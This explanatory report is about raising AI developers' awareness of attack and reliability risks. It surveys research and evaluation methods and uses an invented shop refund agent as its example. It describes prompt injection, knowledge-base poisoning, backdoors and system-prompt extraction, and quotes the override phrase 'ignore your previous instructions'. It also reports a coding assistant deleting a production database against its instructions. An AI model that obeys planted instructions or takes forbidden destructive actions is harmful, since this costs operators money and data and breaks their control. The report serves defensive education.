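# Methods for raising AI developers' awareness of attack-resilience and reliability risks

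## What are these risks, and what does it mean to be aware of them?

AI developers are people who build or adapt an AI model or a system around one, from engineers at the largest laboratories to a data scientist in a bank. Their systems carry two kinds of technical risk. The first is that someone may attack the system to make it err, leak information or act against its operator's wishes. Attack-resilience is how well the system keeps working as intended during such an attack. The second is that the system may go wrong without being attacked, because its inputs have changed, its answers vary from run to run, or an unusual case has come up. Reliability is how consistently the system works as intended when no one is attacking it, in both ordinary and unusual conditions.

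Governments, standards bodies, universities and companies try to draw developers' attention to both risks through ethics guidelines, checklists, threat catalogues, courses, warnings in programming tools and internal procedures. Each of these is an intervention, meaning something introduced to change what developers know or do. Raising awareness is the first of thirteen principles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. But "awareness" is a vague term, because a developer can know enough about attacks to pass a quiz and still release a system that is easy to attack.

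### An example system

An online shop might use an agent for customer service. An agent is software that sends a prompt to a language model, carries out the action specified in the reply, sends back the result, and repeats until the task ends. The shop's agent reads customers' emails, searches company documents for rules such as the returns policy, and can issue refunds through the payment system. The team that built it pays a laboratory for access to the language model instead of training one itself.

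The shop is invented, but researchers test agents much like this one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, partly on τ-bench, a simulation in which agents talk to airline customers, change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds.

### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system err, leak information or misbehave. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur.

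Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers have made a model misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

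Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, an attacker can fill spam with long runs of words from ordinary business mail. A spam filter trained on these messages then flags so much legitimate mail that it becomes unusable. Damage this broad shows up in the usual accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to spot. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, so that the model learns to put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen category. Testing the model on images without the patch doesn't reveal the backdoor.

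In an extraction attack, someone questions a finished model to find out how it works or what was in its training data. An attacker might type the opening words of a text about a person from that data and get back the rest, including the person's phone number. Attackers can also extract the hidden instructions a company gives its model. For certain models and datasets, researchers recovered more than 60% of such instructions with a small set of fixed queries, one of which asked the model to repeat the conversation.

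Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. It works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. In the direct form, the user types the instructions. In the indirect form, a third party plants them where the model will come across them, and the user is often the victim. For example, an email assistant might read a malicious message and forward the user's private mail to a stranger. The shop's agent is vulnerable in two ways. A customer's email could contain a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, stating that a manager has already approved a full refund. Someone with access to the company's documents could also add a false returns policy, and a single well-made document can be enough. Security people call this second attack "knowledge base poisoning", which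 can be confusing because the attack doesn't change the training data. Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection.

They also warn that current defences do not stop every technique. They advise designers to assume that an injection can succeed and to limit what the model can then do, for instance by splitting the work among several models with different permissions.

### How systems fail without an attacker

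AI systems can fail without being attacked. Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with two examples. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database even though its instructions forbade it, and a New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. The shop's team might test its agent in spring, on orders of one item that the buyer kept. In December, half the emails might come from people returning presents that someone else bought. Smaller changes can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues renamed parameters, altered date formats and changed the layout of the data that an agent's tools returned, then divided the success rate after the change by the rate before it. For most models the ratio was close to 1, at least on the changes tried. Rewording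 the task without changing its meaning, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", lowered the success rate of some models more.

Inconsistent answers are a separate problem because they occur even when the input stays the same. The same researchers ran every task five times, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the score measures consistency, and a developer can plan around a task that never works. These scores were low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how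 well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) rose only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks. The evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 GAIA tasks, with only one way of building the agent for each benchmark.

Agents also make errors on rare inputs, such as an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift card. These errors barely change an average score, yet they can do the most harm. Rabanser and colleagues left harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still average well. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Severe violations were rare, although the judge was another language model, which can also make mistakes.

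### Why people group the two risks, and where they part

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, puts both risks under one of its seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety". A self-assessment checklist for developers followed in 2020. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data-protection guidance, lists the requirement's four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Both risks can cause users the same harm. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong account has lost the money whether an attack or a malfunction sent it there. In its advice to the expert group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe.

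The two risks differ for developers because an attacker deliberately searches for the worst case. Suppose, for illustration, that one email in 10,000 has a wording that makes the agent refund the wrong order, and that the shop receives 500 emails a day. By chance, the fault occurs about once every 20 days. An attacker who finds the wording can send it 500 times in a morning, and if the agent reacts the same way each time, all 500 attempts succeed. Finding a wording that works can be quick. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically let an attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs evade it after fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also practise on their own model, since an input that fools one model often fools another.

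The two risks therefore need different remedies. Retrying after a timeout helps with an unreliable connection but not with a malicious email, because the email's content doesn't change. A remedy for one risk can also worsen the other. For example, adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked inputs with the correct labels, makes the classifier harder to evade but usually lowers its accuracy on clean data.

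The research literature also tends to treat attacks separately from other failures. The NIST vocabulary leaves out failures that involve no attacker, and Rabanser and colleagues leave out attacks. The NIST document uses "robustness" to mean withstanding an adversary, while Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean coping with faults and rephrasings, so a developer who reads that a model is "robust" has to find out what it is robust against.

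### What ordinary test scores hide

All the numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose the shop puts a classifier in front of its agent to separate honest refund claims from fraudulent ones. The classifier is right 98% of the time on ordinary emails, but only 30% of the time on emails that fraudsters have reworded to get past it. If one email in 1,000 is reworded this way, accuracy over the whole inbox is 0.999 × 98% + 0.001 × 30%, or about 97.9%. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point below the accuracy on ordinary emails, even though seven in ten attacks get through.

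An agent with a good score can also be unreliable because small errors compound over many steps. If the agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a 20-step refund with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one in five of these tasks fails, and the chance of completing five in a row is about 37%. To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.95% of its steps right.

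Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice an error and correct it, which helps. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks, in which case more tasks finish overall but the same kind of customer repeatedly gets poor service. A developer cannot tell from a single success rate which of these is happening. An agent that always fails on gift-card orders can have the same score as one that fails at random, but only in the first case can the team route the orders that will fail to a human.

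### Five steps of awareness

In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) suspected that missing knowledge, the common explanation for the lack of defences in industry, was too simple an explanation. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about barriers to learning about attacks, assessing the risk to their own systems, and putting defences in place. This process can be divided further into five steps: knowledge of a risk, recognition of it in one's own system, assessment of its size, action on it, and the outcome for the system. The developer of the shop's agent could stop at any of these steps.

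A developer may not know about these risks at all. If she came to the job from statistics, she may never have heard of prompt injection, and she will test only with polite emails from real customers.

Or she has read about it and could explain it to a colleague, but the article was about people typing tricks into a chat window. Her agent has no chat window, and she doesn't realize that emails and the returns policy are also text the model reads. Recognition can fail in the same way for reliability. She knows that language models give varying answers but thinks of this as a matter of style, when in her system it determines whether somebody gets paid.

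Once the developer sees the problem, she needs to know how often a planted instruction gets through and how large a refund the agent can issue before anyone looks. Finding out takes a batch of hostile test emails. Testing reliability takes running the same honest email many times, since one successful run is almost no evidence that the next will succeed. Without such tests she is guessing, and it is comfortable to guess that an attack or failure is unlikely. Mink and colleagues found that almost none of their participants had tested their models against attack before release, or had even considered it.

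Suppose she does run the tests, and 12 of 200 planted instructions produce a refund. She proposes that a person approve every refund above €100. But the product manager has promised customers instant refunds, the security team considers the model her team's responsibility, and the proposal sits in a queue. The agent therefore behaves as it did before, even though her knowledge, recognition and assessment of the risk are sound.

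A developer can also act on a risk without reducing it. She might add a filter that blocks emails containing "ignore your previous instructions", see all 12 attacks fail, and close the ticket, but an attacker could then get past the filter by rewording the email. New defences often look strong until someone tries an attack that their designers did not foresee, so Vassilev and colleagues want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Reliability fixes can also cause new problems. If she makes the agent retry whenever the payment system is slow to respond, some customers will get their money twice.

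The steps do not have to happen in order, and a system can improve without the developer being aware of the risks. For example, a payment system that refuses any refund above €100 without a human signature limits the shop's losses even if the developer has never heard of prompt injection.

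## How much do AI developers know, and what stops them acting?

Researchers began asking AI developers about attacks in earnest around 2020. Most of the developers they questioned over the next three years trained their own models for tasks such as forecasting sales or classifying images. Agents like the shop's were not yet common, so we can't learn from this research how many developers understand prompt injection today. It does show in some detail how a developer can hear about an attack and still not act.

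### What developers had heard of

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer who built the models and the person who secured the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of these organisations had neither the tools nor the know-how to protect their models and were still concentrating on conventional security. Security staff therefore often couldn't have helped a developer who was worried about attacks.

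Boenisch and colleagues then surveyed individual developers. Between July and October 2020, 1,471 people opened their online questionnaire and 94 finished it. Excluding students left 83, according to the original paper, though a later paper gives the sample as 72. The questionnaire briefly explained four attacks, including evasion and poisoning, so that respondents could recognize them without knowing their names. Still, 24% of respondents had heard of none of them.

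The researchers also built an awareness score from 13 of their questions about attacks and defences. The least aware respondent scored 0 and the most aware scored 1, so the score shows only how respondents compared with each other. About 65% called securing their models important or very important, but this opinion barely correlated with awareness (0.07). Years of experience with machine learning correlated most strongly (0.36). People who designed custom models or wrote their own tools scored higher than people who only applied existing libraries. Academic degree, company size and working with personal data made no detectable difference. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they had learned about the subject through practice, two thirds through self-study and only 30% at university.

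AI developers may have known even less in 2020 than the survey suggests. It offered no payment and stated its subject at the start, which probably attracted people who already cared about security and encouraged them to call it important.

### Knowing about an attack but misplacing it

A questionnaire can't show what developers have in mind when they tick "poisoning". In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff to draw a system they worked on and mark where someone might attack it. The interviewers described specific attacks only afterwards. Two multinationals had declined to take part after internal risk assessments.

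Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked. Others confused these attacks with ordinary break-ins. One took a "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module. Another thought an attacker would need to know which keys the company used to carry out evasion, although being able to query the model is often enough. A developer who believes this will tighten access to the server and think she has dealt with evasion, so she fails to recognize the risk despite knowing something about it.

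Seven participants doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack their system, and four thought somebody else was responsible. Thirteen mentioned conventional defences such as passwords or encryption. Eight had measures in place that would hinder an attack on the model, but often for other reasons. For example, several had people checking the model's work but had never thought of this as protection.

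Part of the confusion may come from the research literature, which usually studies one model on its own. Six participants described systems with several models or pipelines, and five described the larger product around the model. Developers of such systems have to work out where a published attack on a single classifier could happen in them.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, put similar questions to a larger group of 139 people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and online communities. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security, and 28.7% about attacks on models. The researchers first asked about the most pressing security challenges without naming any attack. They classed 21 of the concerns raised as attacks on machine learning, 35 as conventional security, and 52 as related to data, often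 too vague to classify further.

They also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most read the descriptions properly, although some reported high concern about the made-up attack.

People who said they knew about attacks on models were more concerned about them and reported more protective measures. The same was true of people who had already experienced an attempt to get around their AI system, who expected an attack, or whose organisations were further along in using AI. This gives some support to the idea that awareness leads to action, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. An organisation that monitors its systems closely will both find more attacks and have more measures to report. The measures were also broad, such as documentation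 and incident response, and a team can have both without any defence that would stop an evasion attempt.

### Why developers did not learn about attacks

Mink and colleagues looked for the obstacles directly. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on Upwork, a freelancing site, with an advertisement that did not mention security. They asked participants about their projects and learning habits before raising security. The projects included work on property prices, bank recommendations, speech transcription and military data.

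Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on models, and only one had implemented a defence. At least ten therefore knew something about these attacks but had not defended against them, and a lack of knowledge can't explain those cases. The sample was small and came from one website, so the proportions may not hold for developers in general. The researchers were also looking for obstacles, not counting how common each one was.

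They sort the obstacles into three groups: exposure, assessment and implementation. Exposure covers why developers never hear about attacks, or hear about them in a form they can't use. So much new work appears in this field that the participants mostly learned what a task, an employer or a degree required, and hardly any of these required learning about attacks. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, had been given a task that explicitly involved attacks, and that participant's team still had to convince its data suppliers that such attacks were real. The security training that companies assigned covered passwords, data access and phishing.

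Three participants had come across attacks in their university courses. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence. Several others had heard of attacks only by chance, through podcasts or sites such as Medium and Reddit, which tended to describe attacks but not defences. Research papers did include defences, but participants found the papers hard to read and harder to apply. Colleagues in this field recommend courses and explain difficult papers, but they were little help here because most hadn't heard of the subject either. Only one participant had access to model security specialists.

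Most of these obstacles stop developers at the first step, knowledge, and a few stop them at recognition. Several participants assumed security had nothing to do with models. They knew someone could steal the training data but did not realise that a finished model could leak it too. Another participant had enjoyed a podcast about people fooling image detectors but had never connected it with work.

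### Why they could not judge the risk

The second group of obstacles, assessment, concerns how well developers can tell how exposed their own systems are. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model against attack, and none monitored a released model for attacks. Those who tracked accuracy might have noticed broad damage from poisoning, but probably not evasion that affected a few inputs.

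Some participants had unsound reasons for being confident that they were safe. One worked for a data-science contractor that let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet. This participant had heard of evasion but saw little to worry about, believing that an attacker would first need deep access to the company's internal systems. Evasion needs no such access, so the service was probably open to attack. Another participant, whose clients could query models built on sensitive financial data, relied on the security team as a first line of defence. A security team can keep strangers out of a network, but these clients already had permission to send queries.

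Both of these people stopped at the recognition stage and never measured the risk, because they had already decided that the attack could not happen to them or that someone had dealt with it.

Such mistakes also appeared during the interviews. Towards the end, the interviewers gave everyone a definition and several examples of attacks, and some participants then formed wrong ideas about what an attacker needs or which defences work. Correcting these ideas took a detailed discussion. This suggests a risk in trying to raise awareness with a paragraph in a guideline or a short message in a programming tool, because developers can read it, agree with it, and still misunderstand their own system.

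### Why they did not act

The third group of obstacles, implementation, stops developers at the action step. One obstacle is how companies divide the work. Poisoning enters during data collection, developers may have to defend against it during training, and the damage appears only once the product is in use. Different teams often handled these stages and knew little about each other. Some data scientists could not say how their data had been gathered or whether anyone had checked it, yet treated it as safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. Contact with security departments was also rare, and a participant in banking said that the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds".

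It was usually unclear whose job it was to defend a model. Participants variously suggested the web developers, the IT department, a security programmer and the owner of the company. Some felt responsible themselves, and one had removed private information from a dataset without being asked because it seemed right. Others did only what their role required. Only one participant knew of a dedicated team for attacks on models.

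Where somebody might have taken the job on, it had to compete with other work, and projects ran to short deadlines. The defence contractor's employee estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. Some defences also reduce a model's accuracy, and participants disagreed about whether that was acceptable. One thought that customers would accept the loss if an attack could bring down the whole project. Another said that a bank would not, because every loss of accuracy costs it money, and that the security people should adapt to the modellers.

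The last obstacle was that none of the participants knew of a toolkit for testing and defending models, although such toolkits existed by 2023. Many said they would look for a ready-made Python package or a function in their cloud provider's service if they had to build a defence.

None of these studies measured the final step, outcome. Mink and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not attack the participants' systems, so they couldn't measure how vulnerable the systems were or whether the one defence worked. The other teams' surveys and interviews have the same limitation.

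### Does a security background make developers more concerned?

Teaching developers conventional security might make them worry about their models as well. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which also covers a trial of security games with students, reports evidence for this from a survey of 12 professionals. It concludes that people with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning makes no difference. Although the paper is recent, some of the respondents were recruited at a conference in March 2023.

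The evidence does not support the conclusion. According to the paper, question 13 measured concern, but in the printed questionnaire question 13 is about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. The appendix tables instead show answers to a question about how relevant security is to machine learning. This looks like a numbering error, and the question used is at least closer to the subject. But a developer can believe that security is highly relevant to machine learning in general without worrying about her own model.

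A more serious problem is that Kakkad and colleagues miscalculated Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the observed one, given the same row and column totals. This is the sum of the probabilities of the observed table and of every table that is equally or less likely. Kakkad and colleagues calculated only the probability of the observed table, which makes a result look more significant than it is.

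Their figures for security education show the difference. Seven of the 12 respondents had studied security. There are 792 ways to choose seven people out of 12, and 28 of these produce the observed table, a probability of 28/792, or 0.035. That is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and they report a correlation. But the correct value also includes the 29 ways that produce even less likely tables, which brings it to 57/792, or 0.072, above the threshold.

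The other two links the paper reports are weaker. The full test gives p-values of about 0.80 for security experience and about 0.73 for privacy education. For privacy education the paper prints 0.001, which doesn't follow from the formula beside it. The paper's table for machine learning education gives about 0.07, roughly the same as for security education, so the survey gives no grounds for saying that one of these two backgrounds matters and the other doesn't.

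The direction of the answers is also awkward for the claim. Of the seven people who had studied security, one called it "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five who had not. (All seven did choose one of the top two answers, as did four of the five.)

A sample of 12 is too small to rule out a link. Among the 139 people Grosse and colleagues surveyed, those who knew about attacks on models were more concerned about them. But knowing about these attacks is different from having a degree in network security, and Bieringer and colleagues saw how easily people apply ideas from conventional security to models where they don't fit.

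### What developers know about reliability

Developers seem to have been better prepared for failures that don't involve an attacker. Mink and colleagues asked about ordinary testing, though it wasn't their main subject, and found that all the participants evaluated their models automatically in some form. Some also tried unusual inputs by hand, such as negative or very large numbers, odd formats or complicated sentences. One team leader promised a treat to any colleague who could break the model.

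The contractor's employee who misjudged evasion was on a team that regularly ran a statistical comparison between current data and data from a month earlier, which is a sensible check for distribution shift. So this developer recognised one risk, had a way to assess it and acted on it, while misunderstanding another risk to the same kind of system.

Testing before release was more common than checking afterwards. Some participants waited for clients to report errors, and several did not monitor their released models at all. Automatic tests relied mostly on overall scores, which can hide rare errors.

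Developers may also neglect the data that reliability depends on. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who build AI systems and found that they paid too little attention to the quality and cleaning of data, even in fields where errors have serious consequences. According to Mink and colleagues' summary of that research, developers saw such work as laborious and unglamorous and preferred building models. Sambasivan and colleagues partly blame university courses, which give little time to data. If they are right, the obstacle is less ignorance than what the profession rewards, and telling developers again that data quality matters would probably change little.

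Some developers also confuse attack-resilience risks with reliability risks. Some of those who told Grosse and colleagues that evasion was relevant did not see it as a security problem, and one suggested that it might be overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely. A developer who sees it this way might collect more ordinary data, which does little against a deliberate attacker.

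### When low concern is reasonable

Developers may know about attacks and still have good reason not to worry about them. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that their participants may have worried little because harmful attacks on models were still rare. About half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely, and many gave sensible reasons for dismissing particular attacks. One trained models only on data from the company's own clinical studies, so an outsider had little chance to poison it. Others used public training data, so an attacker had no secret data to extract.

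Defences also have to be worth their cost. Suppose a company expects one attack every ten years, and a defence would stop half of the attacks but cost €30,000 a year in staff time and lost accuracy. The defence would prevent one attack every 20 years, at a cost of €600,000. A successful attack on a model that recommends products in an online shop is unlikely to do that much damage, so the company could reasonably accept the risk. An attack on a model that approves loans might do several times that much damage, which would justify the defence.

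Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI system, but only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. In one case, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In another, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job. A third respondent vaguely described systems retrained to give false outputs. The other two reported recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

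Without the vehicle cases, three reports are left, about 2% of the sample. Of the other replies, nine were too unclear to classify, six described data breaches and four described conventional incidents such as stolen computing power. If all the unclear replies and data breaches were attacks on models, the total would be 20, or about 14%. The true figure is probably much closer to 2%, but the survey can't confirm this.

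A lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety because attacks can go unnoticed. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so most of them could not have noticed a subtle one. Researchers found the evasion attempts against the phishing detector described earlier by going through thousands of doubtful samples. A cybersecurity worker interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had often seen ordinary criminals deliberately exploit gaps in the AI or in the processes around it. These criminals had probably never heard of adversarial attacks as a field of research.

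Low concern is therefore reasonable when it rests on an assessment of who can reach the model, what they could gain, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The clinical researcher and the contractor's employee would both tick "unlikely" on a questionnaire, but the researcher had at least part of such an assessment, while the employee relied on a false belief about how evasion works.

Some of the best reasons for low concern about attacks do not apply to agents. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for dismissing both poisoning and evasion was that outsiders could not access the data, but the shop's agent reads email from anyone who knows the address. Several respondents also doubted that an attacker would have a motive, but this agent pays out money, which gives attackers one. Its developer would need some other reason to consider attacks a minor risk,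 such as a fixed limit on refunds.

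## How can one tell whether an intervention has worked?

Suppose the online shop's managers give their developers a checklist of attacks on agents. The developers complete it in ten minutes and call it clear and helpful. The managers still don't know whether it helped anyone find a weakness, or whether a malicious email is now less likely to trigger a refund.

The developers' praise is evidence of usability, which is how easily people can use an intervention. Effectiveness is how far the intervention causes the change its designers wanted. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, stress that effectiveness is a causal claim about a particular setting, and distinguish it from efficacy, which is whether an intervention can produce the desired result under ideal conditions. If a developer working alone in a laboratory used the checklist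 to find a prompt injection risk, that would demonstrate efficacy. For the checklist to be effective at the shop, she would also have to persuade the product manager to let her fix the risk.

Usability and effectiveness can conflict. Designers often want a tool to make developers question their usual way of working, yet they test how smoothly it fits into that work. Berman and colleagues reviewed one study that compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The study noted that automation saved users time but might leave them understanding less.

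### How researchers have evaluated responsible-AI tools

Responsible-AI tools help developers deal with ethical problems, such as a model that treats some groups unfairly. Late in 2022, Berman and colleagues collected 243 of them from earlier reviews and a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, a computer science archive. They removed 98, including 17 sets of abstract principles and 35 low-level methods that developers couldn't use directly. They then chose 27 of the remaining 145 that differed in type, development stage and maker. Ten were software toolkits, six documentation formats and five workshop guides. One researcher extracted the passages about evaluation from 37 publications on these tools. Two researchers then sorted the passages into themes over several rounds, and all three discussed the result.

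Most evaluations were small, qualitative and focused on usability. Nine publications reported workshops and seven gave worked examples. Three used think-aloud interviews, in which people describe their thoughts while using a tool, and in three others the tool's makers described their own experience with it. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two reported "initial effectiveness" from a classroom and a series of pilot workshops, and a third argued that a workshop guide had social impact because it helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth acknowledged that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

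Many evaluators described their studies as realistic, but they often gave participants a public dataset to analyse, such as 1994 US census data. They tended to recruit through their own contacts, and some recruited only at the large technology company where they worked. Participants usually worked alone. In one study, the researchers told each participant to act as the team's decision-maker and review a colleague's analysis. Nobody had to persuade a manager or another department, which many of the developers in the previous section struggled to do.

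Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so their counts don't show how common each kind of evaluation is. They also couldn't see evaluations that companies kept private. None of the 27 tools was mainly about attack-resilience, so the findings apply to security tools only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since security checklists and toolkits have to work on the same developers in the same companies. Security evaluators also have an advantage, because counting successful attacks is easier than agreeing on a measure of fairness.

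Later reviews found much the same. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools and found evidence for 82 of them (36.3%) that someone had checked usability or effectiveness. They set a low bar, since a hypothetical case study or a test of the code was enough. (They give the number of unchecked tools as 151, but 226 − 82 is 144, which also fits their figure of 63.7%.)

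In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two included controlled experiments. The shortage of experiments is partly to be expected, since many of the studies describe current practice rather than evaluate an intervention. The review also found that more developers have reported using responsible-AI tools in their daily work since about 2023, whereas many participants in earlier studies had never heard of them. Deng and colleagues want researchers to test interventions in companies and follow them over time.

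### A measure for each step

Berman and colleagues advise evaluators to begin with a theory of change, which sets out the chain of causes that should lead from a tool to its goal. For the shop's checklist, the links could be the five steps of awareness: knowledge, recognition, assessment, action and outcome. An evaluator can measure each of them.

A quiz measures knowledge. It is cheap and gives everyone the same questions, but a good score is weak evidence of what people will do. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes earlier research by Naiakshina and colleagues on password storage, which found that developers who understood the security concepts did not always produce secure solutions. Evaluators can also mislabel knowledge as behaviour. *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021), a paper on security games for industrial software developers, divides awareness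 into perception, protection and behaviour, but defines behaviour as the knowledge and intention to write secure code, so developers could improve on all three without changing the code they write.

To measure recognition, evaluators can ask developers to list the threats to their own system and compare the lists with one made by specialists. They should report both the share of real threats that a developer found and the share of her entries that were right, because counting only correct entries would reward padding. Suppose the specialists find ten threats to the shop's agent. One developer lists six, all of them on the specialists' list. Another lists 30 and gets eight right. The second developer has more correct entries, but her other 22 could waste the team's time. Both figures could still be wrong if the specialists missed a threat.

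A developer's assessment of the risk is harder to measure. Before sending the agent 200 planted instructions, an evaluator could ask the developer how many will succeed. If she says two and 12 succeed, she has underestimated the success rate by a factor of six. But the size of the risk also depends on how often real attackers will try, and there is usually no known figure to check her estimate of that against. Once she has seen the test result, the evaluator needs a different system or a new set of attacks to measure her judgement again.

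To measure whether developers act on the risks, evaluators can count the tests they run and the defences they add. Records from the company's software are better evidence than developers' own reports, but they don't show whether the work was any good, so a high count can be misleading. For example, Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to justify their model.

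The outcome is the share of attacks that succeed or, for reliability, the share of ordinary tasks that fail over repeated runs. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but it depends on the attacks and tasks the evaluator chooses. The evaluator also needs new attacks after a fix, since a filter may stop only the old ones. Even if none of 200 new attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

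The outcome can also improve for reasons unrelated to the intervention. For example, the laboratory that makes the shop's language model might release a version that better resists planted instructions. Attacks would then succeed less often even if every developer had ignored the checklist. It helps to measure whether developers changed their work as well as whether the outcome improved, because an improvement without such a change probably had another cause.

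### What each kind of study can show

Satisfaction surveys measure whether people found an intervention clear, useful or enjoyable. They can reveal a confusing question or a course that is too long, but they can't show that anyone acted differently.

A before-and-after comparison measures the same thing twice, for example how many developers run an attack test in the month before a course and the month after. It can show a change but not what caused it. Deng and colleagues report that companies put more effort into responsible AI when they expect regulation or when customers ask for it, so if a new law is approaching, more developers may run attack tests even without the course.

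Ordinary events can change such figures considerably, as research on phishing training shows. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, and many companies send their staff fake ones as training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts. On average, they therefore fell for phishing emails at least three times as often as other staff. The rate also dropped in summer, when many people were on leave. A company that hired in spring, trained everyone in June and measured again in August could see a large improvement even if the training had no effect.

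A randomised comparison deals with this problem by letting chance decide who receives the intervention. New laws, holidays and better models then affect both groups, so a difference larger than chance would explain is probably due to the intervention. Researchers can run such a comparison in a laboratory, as the makers of Farsight did with their tool for spotting possible harms while writing prompts, or inside an organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month randomised experiment in which researchers sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. They concluded that the training had limited value. Witts's report on a conference talk by two of the researchers, *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the resulting reduction in phishing rates at just 1.7%.

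Randomised studies can still disagree. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* also assigned groups at random, and reports that fake emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, found that training after a failed test did not make people more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. The studies tested general staff in different organisations with different training, so a company can't assume that any one result applies to it. They do show that large randomised trials of security training are possible, and that a popular kind of training can prove ineffective when tested this way.

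Researchers can observe developers at work in a company by visiting, attending meetings or reading records. They might see that the shop's team copies last month's answers into the checklist, or that it finds real problems and then waits weeks for approval to fix them, both of which a laboratory experiment would miss. But observers can't tell what the team would have done without the checklist, and few researchers get this kind of access. Only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people at work.

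Berman and colleagues describe a trade-off between internal validity (how well a study supports a causal claim) and external validity (how well its results apply elsewhere). A tightly controlled experiment on one invented dataset has high internal validity but low external validity, while the reverse is usually true of a long study of several companies. Berman and colleagues suggest that researchers combine observation with experiments and study whole teams at several sites, since developers rarely build a system alone.

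### What can distort the result

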